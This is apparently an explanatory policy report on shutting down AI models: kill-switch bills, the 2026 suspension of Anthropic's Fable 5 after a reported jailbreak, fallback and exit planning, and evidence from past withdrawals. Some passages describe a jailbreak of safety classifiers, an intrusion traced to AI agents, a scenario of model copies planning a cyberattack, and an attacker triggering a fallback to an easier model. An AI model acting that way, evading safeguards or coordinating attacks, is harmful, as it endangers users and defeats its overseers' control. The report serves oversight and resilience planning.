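Even if the law had clearly applied, the department could not have used it in time to stop this attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, the department would not have known which company to order. Its power would have been useful only afterwards, for instance to suspend similar tests. The attack also fits awkwardly under European law. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that, of the four kinds of harm that make an incident "serious" enough to report, only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly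 apply.

A rival proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let the developer decide when to use it, so there would be no government order to appeal. Its sponsor, the Republican senator John Kennedy, asked the Senate to fast-track the bill on 16 September 2026 (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Such a request needs the consent of every senator, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Because a single objection blocked it, the episode is little evidence of how the Senate would vote.

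The Kill Switch Act was with a House subcommittee when Perez described it in early October. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and that Moran will co-chair a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen members. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

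### Who should hold the power

The main argument for giving government the power to order a stop is that a developer may bear only part of the harm from a disaster. In the earlier example, such a developer waited until the chance of disaster reached 20%, although society's threshold was 2%. Kennedy's bill would not close that gap, because a company with a working shutdown switch would still have the same reasons to wait. An official who answers for the public's losses has more reason to act at the lower threshold.

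An official can also be wrong. Paul objected that a broad mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about businesses that depend on a model. The Kill Switch Act's high thresholds partly address this concern, since few medical products would meet them. But many ordinary products run on a few large models, so an order against one model could still disrupt a hospital.

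The bill requires officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write the rules on what developers should be able to do. When the Secretary issues an emergency order, the bill requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident. The risk of disruption arises when a shutdown is carried out, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required the developer to consider it then.

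Political misuse is harder to guard against. A government that can switch off a company's main product has leverage over that company in unrelated disputes. The Kill Switch Act requires consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress and access to the courts. The consultation offers little protection, because the president appoints all three officials. The appeal would be slow for a company losing customers every day. A petition does not suspend the order, and it counts as refused if the Secretary does not answer within five days.

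Winning in court after a stop has been ordered may achieve little. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department then withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

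The two sides propose different safeguards. Kennedy would keep the switch under private control, which prevents political misuse but does not change the developer's incentives. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy answered that another study could only delay action. Anthropic objected to the export-control directive, but accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Perez wants developers to maintain the ability to stop an agent at several points, and wants a public emergency power over the underlying infrastructure. He would also give supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. That would help officials, who may fail to act in time or may act on a misunderstanding if they depend on the developer's account.

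A power of this kind could change how developers behave before any crisis. An order must be proportionate, so if a developer can suspend one account or disable one function, officials have a reason to ask for no more than that. Developers might therefore build finer controls than the law requires. Nobody has observed this yet, because the Kill Switch Act has never been in force.

The developers' objections and the American bills barely cover how a stop should end. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it. Aviation has a better model. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. The US regulator lifted its order in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. An order to stop an AI system could use a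 similar test for restarting and lapse after, say, ten days unless officials published their evidence. The government could still act fast, and a mistaken or vindictive order would do less damage.

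## How organisations plan to work without an AI system

The customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had no part in the decision. Customers who lose a system this way may not receive compensation either. In *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, the British industry group NEPIC quotes a supplier's contract that excludes liability for any losses a customer suffers "because of a Service Suspension", so the customer has to rely on whatever it arranged beforehand.

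A hypothetical health insurer receives 10,000 requests a day to approve treatment, 1,000 of them urgent. An AI model from an outside supplier decides every request, and the insurer wants a plan in case it loses access to the model.

### From inventory to restart

The insurer starts by listing every place where it uses AI. The model that decides requests is easy to find, but the company that runs its phone lines may use the same model to transcribe calls, and the company that scans doctors' letters may use it to read handwriting. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is in phones, laptops and networks, and that anyone who wanted to shut it down would first have to find all of it. Suppliers also have their own suppliers. At the largest banks in the euro area, an outsourcing contract involves four subcontractors on average, according to the European Central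 Bank's summary *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025). The insurer therefore has to ask each supplier which models it relies on and how it would manage without them.

The next step is to rank the functions by the harm an interruption would cause. Urgent approvals come first and marketing emails last. The ranking also has to account for which functions depend on others. Scanning is clerical work, but it ranks as high as urgent approvals because nobody can approve an urgent request without reading the letter.

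Planners then set the longest tolerable interruption for each function, using two measures. The *recovery time objective* is how soon the function must work again, and the *recovery point objective* is how much recent data the organisation can tolerate losing. Financial firms in the EU record both in an official register. *The DORA Register of Information*, a guide by the consultancy Projective Group, advises them to check the entries against their own analysis of what an interruption would do to the business. Our insurer decides that an urgent request can wait one day and a routine one ten days. It should base these limits on the harm to patients, because limits based on how fast the IT department expects to restore the service will always make the plan appear to work.

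Once the limits are set, the insurer can choose a fallback and test it. A tabletop discussion may reveal that the deputy's phone number is wrong, but only a day of real requests will show how many the fallback can handle. Few organisations seem to have tested even the shutdown itself. A Kiteworks survey found that 79% of respondents had no tested way to shut down an active agent, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. An organisation that has successfully tested its shutdown could still have no way of doing the agent's work afterwards.

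The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed how to stop AI agents in interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an autonomous agent immediately. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, this may take more than ending the agent's process. The organisation also needs controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the computers running the model. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants named people to be responsible for the agent and to watch it in real time. It also suggests running experiments in office hours at first, when more staff are around to intervene.

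Some of these precautions can prevent a switch to a fallback. The NCSC advises organisations to block all network connections except those on an approved list, and to use passwords and keys that expire quickly. If the insurer's list contains only its main supplier, or its key to a second supplier's service has expired, the switch will fail. The insurer should therefore practise disconnecting the old system and connecting the new one in the same exercise.

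The last step is returning to the AI system, which begins with checking the actions it had already started. An opinion piece in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Staff must find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The insurer has a similar problem with approvals. If the model comes back and works through its old queue, it may approve again, or refuse, operations that staff have already approved. Someone has to reconcile the two sets of records first, and the plan should name the person who decides when they are reconciled well enough to restart the model.

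### Choosing a fallback

The table compares five fallbacks for an office process like the insurer's. The entries are rough judgements, and a real organisation would have to measure its own fallbacks.

| Fallback | Cost of keeping it ready | Time to switch | Quality | What could disable it together with the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier's model | Another contract and regular testing | Minutes if connected, weeks if not | Similar, with different mistakes | A shared cloud company, or an order covering both models |
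| Weaker model from the same supplier | Low | Minutes | Lower, mainly on hard cases | The supplier's failure, or a fault in both models |
| Self-hosted model | High: computers and specialists | Minutes if already running | Usually lower | A fault in both models |
| Older software | Moderate: maintenance | Hours or days | Predictable but narrow | Missing data that only the AI now produces |
| Staff | High: wages for spare hours | Hours or days | Good on hard cases, but varies between people | Office tools that contain the same model |

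The usual advice is to have a second supplier. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that organisations should avoid depending on one provider where they can. But Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects small companies to depend on the same few advanced models, because they have less money to spend on a range of them.

A second supplier helps less if it depends on the same services as the first. Suppose an insurer pays for contracts with two suppliers, each of which is unavailable on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both will be down on one day in 10,000. If half of each supplier's failures come from a cloud company that both use, both will be down on about one day in 200, which is 50 times as often.

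Self-hosting means running a model's weights on computers that the organisation controls. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend local deployment to protect the UK against a "foreign kill switch", and want national risk registers to include the loss of access to advanced AI. NEPIC warns that hosting a model in the UK will not prevent a shutdown if the supplier can connect to the data centre and stop the service. These positions are compatible, because an organisation that holds the weights and runs them itself can continue without the supplier. It will usually have to accept a less capable model, since developers don't release the weights of many of their strongest models. If the shutdown is due to a fault that its own model shares, the organisation should stop that model too.

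### Eighteen days without the model

If the supplier withdraws the insurer's model for 18 days, the insurer can use either an older, weaker model that handles 7,000 requests a day or staff who handle 1,500. The older model would leave 3,000 requests undecided each day, creating a backlog of 54,000. Staff alone would leave 8,500 undecided each day, creating a backlog of 153,000.

When the main model returns, it has to handle 10,000 new requests a day as well as the backlog. If it can decide 11,000 a day, the backlog shrinks by 1,000 a day and takes 54 days to clear if the weaker model filled in, or 153 days if staff worked alone. An interruption of less than three weeks therefore disrupts the service for about ten weeks with the weaker model and more than five months with staff alone. Without spare capacity, the backlog would never shrink. Renting extra capacity for the weeks after the return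 may be cheaper than keeping a better fallback all year.

The total delay differs even more than the backlogs do, because a larger backlog also lasts longer. Requests wait a combined 1.9 million days with the weaker model and 13.1 million days with staff alone, almost seven times as many.

The order in which staff handle requests matters as much as their speed. If they take requests as they arrive, they spend the 18 days on requests from the first 2.7 days, and some urgent requests wait 15 days. If they take urgent requests first, they can decide all 1,000 that arrive each day and still have time for 500 routine ones. The backlog is still 153,000, but all of it is routine, and the longest routine wait rises only from 15 days to 17.

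Suppose each day's delay causes one unit of harm for a routine request and 50 for an urgent one. If staff take requests in order of arrival, the delays cause about 77 million units of harm. Taking urgent requests first reduces this to 13 million. The weaker model, working in order of arrival, would reduce it to about 11 million. The insurer therefore gains almost as much from sorting the queue as from using a fallback nearly five times as fast. Doing both would reduce the harm to about 2 million units.

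Sorting has to work without the AI, but in the hospital example the AI tool judged urgency. The insurer could ask doctors to mark urgent requests on the form. If they failed to mark one urgent request in ten, the harm with staff alone would rise from 13 million to about 20 million units, still far better than with no sorting. Marking too many requests would be a bigger problem. If doctors, who want their own patients seen quickly, marked 2,000 requests a day as urgent, the staff could not keep up even with those.

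Even with sorting, staff working alone would break the ten-day limit for routine requests in any interruption longer than about ten and a half days. With the weaker model handling urgent requests first, the longest routine wait would be six days.

The insurer can also combine the two. Suppose the weaker model refuses 700 of the 7,000 requests it handles each day, and most of its mistakes are among those refusals. If checking a refusal takes as long as deciding a request, the staff can check all 700 and decide another 800 requests themselves. The shortfall drops to 2,200 requests a day and the final backlog to 39,600, and patients have some protection from the weaker model's errors.

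### How a fallback decays

These figures assume that the staff can still decide 1,500 requests a day in an emergency, which becomes less likely with each year they go without practice. If 15% of the staff leave each year and their replacements learn only to supervise the AI, about half of the people who once did the work by hand will remain after four years. They will be slower, and the rules on which treatments to approve will have changed.

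Suppose the loss of skill halves the staff's output to 750 requests a day. They can no longer keep up with the 1,000 urgent requests that arrive daily, and after 18 days 4,500 of these are waiting. The loss of skill does little visible damage until output falls below the number of urgent cases, when patients who need urgent decisions start having to wait.

Spare hours look like waste in any budget that leaves out the emergency, so a manager who needs people for other work will take them. Demand may also grow. If fast decisions encourage doctors to send 15,000 requests a day, staff who could once handle 15% of the requests can handle only 10%, even if they have forgotten nothing.

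Backup software also goes out of date. The insurer may change the format of its records without updating the old program that reads them. A second supplier may retire the model the insurer tested. A self-hosted model will still run, but its instructions may refer to last year's rules.

The obvious remedy is to keep using the fallback. The insurer could have staff decide 500 requests a day by hand and rotate the job, so that everyone does it about one day in three. It would also learn how often people and the AI disagree. This would use a third of the staff's full manual capacity every day for a benefit that may never come, which makes it easy to cut. Handling 500 requests a day also would not prove that the staff could handle 1,500, so the insurer would still need an occasional full day without the AI.

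### Requiring suppliers to provide a fallback

A proposal called *safe fallback* would make AI providers responsible for part of this planning. Regulators would require providers to be able to move users quickly from a dangerous model to a weaker one that they have more reason to trust, or to a system without AI. The nearest precedent is the rule that hospitals must have backup power. Unlike a hospital facing a power cut, though, an AI provider would cause the interruption on purpose. The right substitute is also harder to identify because it depends on the task.

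A company that uses a model to watch its network for intruders might agree and rehearse a plan with the provider in case the model becomes unsafe to use. If the provider receives credible reports that copies of the model are planning a cyberattack together, it notifies every customer that uses the model for security and sends their requests to the model's predecessor, rewording the instructions to suit the older model. The provider also becomes more suspicious that odd requests are attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, and the company brings in human experts to help watch the network. Once the provider has understood and fixed the fault, it moves the customers back.

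The main argument for the proposal is that a provider whose customers can keep working without its system loses less by stopping, so it has reason to stop on weaker evidence. Customers left to themselves may underinvest in fallbacks, because each considers only its own losses and not the benefit to everyone else of making it easier for the provider to stop.

Capacity need not be a major obstacle to switching to a weaker model, because shutting down the stronger model frees the computers it was using, and a weaker model usually needs less computing power for each request. Those computers would not help if they were compromised or an authority had cut their power.

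A more serious objection is that a weaker model is not always safer. It may share the fault, as the developer in the hijacked-requests scenario feared, or have poorer defences against misuse. An attacker who knew that a certain alarm moves every customer to an older model could set off that alarm and then attack the older model, which is easier to fool. Providers would also have to keep repairing and testing old models that earn them little, and customers would presumably pay for this work.

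The proposal also does not help a customer who loses the provider itself, through bankruptcy or an order that covers all of its models, so customers need an exit plan for that case.

### Exit plans in finance

Financial firms have the most detailed legal duties to plan for losing a supplier. *Chapter V* of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to be able to leave a supplier of computing services without disrupting their business, falling short of their regulatory duties or harming service to clients. Their exit plans must be comprehensive, documented and sufficiently tested. *Chapter V*, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also requires firms to keep a register of all their contracts for such services, which amounts to the inventory the invented insurer had to make for itself. An AI model that a bank rents from another company to support a critical function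 would normally come under these rules.

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority distinguishes between a planned exit and a *stressed exit*, which follows events such as the supplier's failure or insolvency. It expects firms to have plans for both kinds of exit from their most important contracts. A firm may choose another supplier, take the work back or find another method, as long as its important services continue. Resolution plans are separate and cover the failure of the bank itself.

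The distinction is useful for AI because a plan for a friendly departure may be useless in an emergency. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* points out that a notice period can look workable in the contract, but that a credible plan has to fit the time available and the controls the firm must rebuild. If a supplier must give 90 days' notice and moving to another takes nine months, the plan leaves a six-month gap. An AI supplier under a shutdown order may give no notice.

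The best supervisory figures on substitutes come from the ECB, which asked the largest euro-area banks how easily they could replace the outside suppliers of their critical functions. Its *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025) reports that at the end of 2023 the banks rated 17.7% of their contracts with these suppliers by value as easy to substitute, 73.7% as difficult and 8.6% as impossible. Of the contracts that were difficult or impossible to substitute, they rated 95% as difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. For about 3% of the total value, they said it was impossible either to replace the supplier or to take the work back.

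These figures cover all outsourcing, not AI specifically. The banks also made the ratings themselves, and a bank that has never tried to leave a supplier can only guess how hard it would be. Large contracts seem harder to replace. At the end of 2022, banks rated 12.5% of contracts by value as impossible to substitute. The ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024) puts the share for the same year at only 5% by number of contracts.

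None of the three ECB publications reports how many exit plans exist, how many have been tested or how many name a realistic substitute. The closest figure is for compliance with the European guidelines on outsourcing, which include exit planning among many other duties. Banks reported that 9.9% of their critical functions did not comply at the end of 2023, yet the same banks found 82% of contract value hard or impossible to substitute. A firm can apparently satisfy the guidelines without having an easy exit, though good plans for difficult exits would also produce this pattern.

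The average bank had 101 critical contracts with outside suppliers, so testing the exit from one contract a month would take more than eight years. Banks will have to test the most important exits properly and settle for a paper review of the rest.

A bank's exit plan may also be realistic only if other banks aren't using theirs at the same time. Half of the money in these contracts goes to 30 suppliers. If one of them fails and 40 banks turn to the same substitute, which has room for five, 35 plans fail, and no bank could have discovered this by testing its own plan. DORA, which has applied since 17 January 2025, partly addresses this problem by letting supervisors oversee the suppliers on which the industry depends, as Kocatepe (2025) explains for the German regulator BaFin in *Not every concentration is a risk*. Supervisors who can read many banks' registers could check whether too many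 banks have named the same substitute.

The figures do little to show whether requiring banks to plan an exit makes them less dependent. The share of contract value that was difficult or impossible to substitute rose from 80% to 82% during 2023, when the European guidelines already called for exit plans but DORA did not yet apply. This small rise in self-reported ratings is weak evidence that the guidelines failed, since dependence might have grown faster without them. A better test would compare how often banks that had rehearsed an exit, and similar banks that had not, went on to sign contracts they could not easily leave.

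## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn

The banks in the ECB's survey could only estimate how hard their suppliers would be to replace. Several groups of users have since lost an AI system, or learned that they would, and their experience is more direct evidence. The cases differ in who made the decision and why, and researchers measured the effect on users' work in only one of them, Italy's ban on ChatGPT.

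| Withdrawal | Notice | Nearest substitute | Prior planning | Measured effect | Later change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | One day | Other coding assistants, or ChatGPT through a workaround | Users improvised | Between no overall change in four days and a 6.4% fall in output over four weeks | More searches for workarounds |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | GPT-5, its successor | OpenAI had a replacement ready | None | OpenAI brought the model back, then retired it later |
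| Anthropic's products in US agencies, from February 2026 | A phase-out | Other developers' models | The order followed a failed contract negotiation | None | Anthropic went to court |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Hours for Anthropic, none for customers | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic could switch the models off, but not by nationality | None | New safeguards and promises to the government |
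| OpenAI's models in Cursor, announced August 2026 | About 11 weeks | Other developers' models | Users had time to prepare | None | Too early to say |

### Three days on sale, eighteen days off

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was available to the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

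Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

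On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that at 1pm the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national-security threat without giving details. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. The export-control directive arrived at 5:21pm, and both models were offline by about 10pm.

The government gave two kinds of reason, one of which was foreign access. According to a Reuters report by Freifeld, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds the possibility that China would copy the model through distillation, or training another model on its answers.

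The other reason was Anthropic's response to the warning. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort". The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei could be reached. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says the company claimed he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says its executives were in touch within 15 minutes.

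Trust between the government and Anthropic was low before the jailbreak. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

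Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), discloses that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos's level.

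In terms of the stopping rule, Anthropic argued that the report barely changed *p*, the probability of a harm that stopping would avert. Officials were more concerned with *L*, the size of the harm if someone went further and reached the abilities behind the safeguards. Both points can be correct. A jailbreak that yields nothing new does no damage itself, but it is some evidence that the safeguards can fail. The two sides disagreed about the technical details that determine how strong that evidence was, and Anthropic did most of the published testing.

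### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

The directive covered foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. To keep serving Americans, the company would have needed to determine each user's citizenship that evening. A user's location would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer in Boston, for example, would also have been covered.

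Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. A client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that a sales platform or coding tool may pass on requests from foreign staff. Anthropic would then see the platform's account, not the person typing.

Even a good check would have let many foreign nationals through. If a model had 100 million users, 40 million of them foreign nationals, and a quick check wrongly passed 1% of those 40 million, 400,000 people would still have access that the order forbids. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so shutting everyone out was the safe way to comply.

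A few weeks earlier, the government had made a narrower request, asking Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. Anthropic had a list of the organisations with access to Mythos, so it knew whose access to end. By contrast, Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

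Anthropic could have verified nationality in advance, but this would have been expensive and intrusive, and the government had never restricted a running model in this way. A plan that identifies safety-critical customers, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, would not have helped, because a hospital on the list might still employ foreign doctors.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restrictions on it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). These partners operate and defend critical infrastructure. Returning this model first makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using it, since it could examine a short list of organisations far more easily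 than the general public.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user receives a notice. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

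Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic is more specific, promising government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and rapid notice of serious jailbreaks.

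Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says it would start deploying protective measures against the most severe class as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Agreement on such a scale before June might have narrowed the dispute, because the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right, though officials could still have distrusted the score.

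The return was conditional. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

The directive restricted who could use Fable 5, while the main technical change in the settlement restricted what the model would do for anyone. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that the model came back to users around the world and that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to address access by foreign nationals. A developer that had spent the 18 days building a citizenship check might have built something the government no longer asked for.

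### What the suspension did to customers

The immediate effect on organisations was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, according to TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*. A company that adopted it on the Tuesday could return to its previous tools on the Saturday. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online throughout.

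Some customers may have had more trouble. Greenberg Traurig warns about software that automatically adopts the newest model. Such software could have moved a company to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to depend on it. Mythos 5's users may also have lost more, since Anthropic describes that model as better than any other at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. But none of these accounts measures lost output, delays or costs. The case shows how quickly a government can remove a model, but it provides very little evidence about what would happen if a government removed one that hospitals or insurers had relied on for years.

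Customers who lose a model to an administrative order usually have no remedy in their contracts, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability. One reason, according to Spencer Fane, is that suppliers typically give credits for short outages and customers may be able to end the contract after a long one, but the 18-day outage fell between the two. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

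The order may have influenced other developers more than it hurt customers. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. A person familiar with the June events had told Axios that companies would not defy the White House after seeing what happened to Anthropic. That explanation is plausible and fits the timing, but an executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary cooperation on releases, and OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing OpenAI's release plans from before 12 June.

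### The federal phase-out

In February 2026 the US government began to withdraw as a customer of Anthropic. The Defense Department wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. When the negotiations failed, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models. It also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

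The label bars the entire military from using Anthropic's models, and also bars defence contractors from using them on Pentagon contracts. A contractor can keep the models for its civilian customers, but it must then separate the two kinds of work, which may be harder than dropping the models altogether. If engineers on both share one coding tool, the contractor has to configure the tool separately for each group or ban the model for everyone. Some contractors would probably choose the ban, much as Anthropic chose to shut out everyone in June, because a rule that covers everyone is easier to follow, and compliance with it is easier to prove.

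A phase-out is easier to manage than an overnight suspension because agencies can test a replacement while the old model still runs. It resembles the planned exit in the Bank of England's rules more than the stressed exit. For ordinary office work, agencies could switch to general-purpose models from other developers. The cost of moving a specialised military or intelligence system depends on software, approvals and staff training that outsiders can't see.

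The order also did not end cooperation. Anthropic coordinated the April release of the first Mythos model with national security agencies, and later agreed with them which companies should receive access. Officials who wanted the company's products out of government offices still wanted influence over its most dangerous model. A political order to leave a supplier may not end every relationship with it, so a contingency plan should specify which contacts will stop and which will continue.

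### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

The best measurements come from Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, an older and milder case. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced the ban over the way OpenAI collected personal data, and it began the next day. The authority lifted it in late April, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns. Developers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare them with Italian developers.

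The method is called difference-in-differences. If output falls by 2% in France, perhaps because Easter is coming, and by 8% in Italy over the same days, researchers attribute the extra six percentage points to the ban. This works only if output in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. The study measured output only by releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install, and the fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation.

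The chance that a developer in that group published a release on a given day was about 2.4%, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. The sample included roughly 960 Italian developers from this group, so the widely cited 50% fall means about a dozen fewer of them published a release each day. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to a fall of about 90%. Broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change.

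Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. The share of Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale on the first working day, and by an average of about 21 points over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by roughly 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers lost output because they were busy restoring access. That is plausible, but they had no data on whether the developers who published less were the people searching for workarounds.

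*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced a 2023 version of the paper and reached a different conclusion. It studied over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before and four after Italy's ChatGPT ban. Overall output did not change significantly. The exception was the daily chance that a user closed an issue (a bug report or task attached to a project), which fell by about a third from an already low 1.4%.

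Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. One explanation is that the ChatGPT of 2023 often misled beginners. The paper cites a study in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Another explanation is that the chatbot distracted them. The paper counts users as less experienced if they opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, a rough measure at best because a veteran programmer can open a new account.

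*Beyond Code*, a longer study by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), found the opposite for beginners. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Output fell most among less experienced developers.

The difference in length may explain part of the disagreement. In the shorter study, the beginners' gain was already shrinking after the second day. Beginners who stop following bad advice may work faster at first, then get stuck on later tasks because they have nobody to ask. The studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output, so this explanation is only a guess. The longer study is more useful for planning because a withdrawal may last for weeks. Its result suggests that an organisation should give junior staff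 extra help first, for instance by pairing them with senior colleagues.

Both studies probably understate what a user lost, because they average over every developer in the sample, including those who never used ChatGPT. If one in three had been using it and the others worked as before, a 6.4% fall overall would mean a fall of about 19% among its users. Developers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, or reach ChatGPT through a workaround. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. Companies that have since built agents and products on a model would have more to rebuild than programmers who had lost a chatbot. Today's models also make fewer of the mistakes that may have held beginners back in 2023.

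*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries and follow-up interviews to study how knowledge workers coped without language models for four days. Gaps appeared in their ways of working, and they came to see the tools differently. Volunteers who know that access will return on the fifth day can put off difficult work, so the study doesn't measure the effects of an unexpected loss. But the method is cheap, and an organisation could use it to improve its inventory of AI uses, because a department that spends four days without AI will probably find some that no manager had listed.

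### When users reject the substitute

A newer model can do the same work and still be a poor replacement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner and complained. OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers but retired it later. The complaints could delay the withdrawal because OpenAI had removed the model to simplify its product and could restore it at little risk to its business. A developer that had found a dangerous fault in a model would have had a much stronger reason to refuse to restore it.

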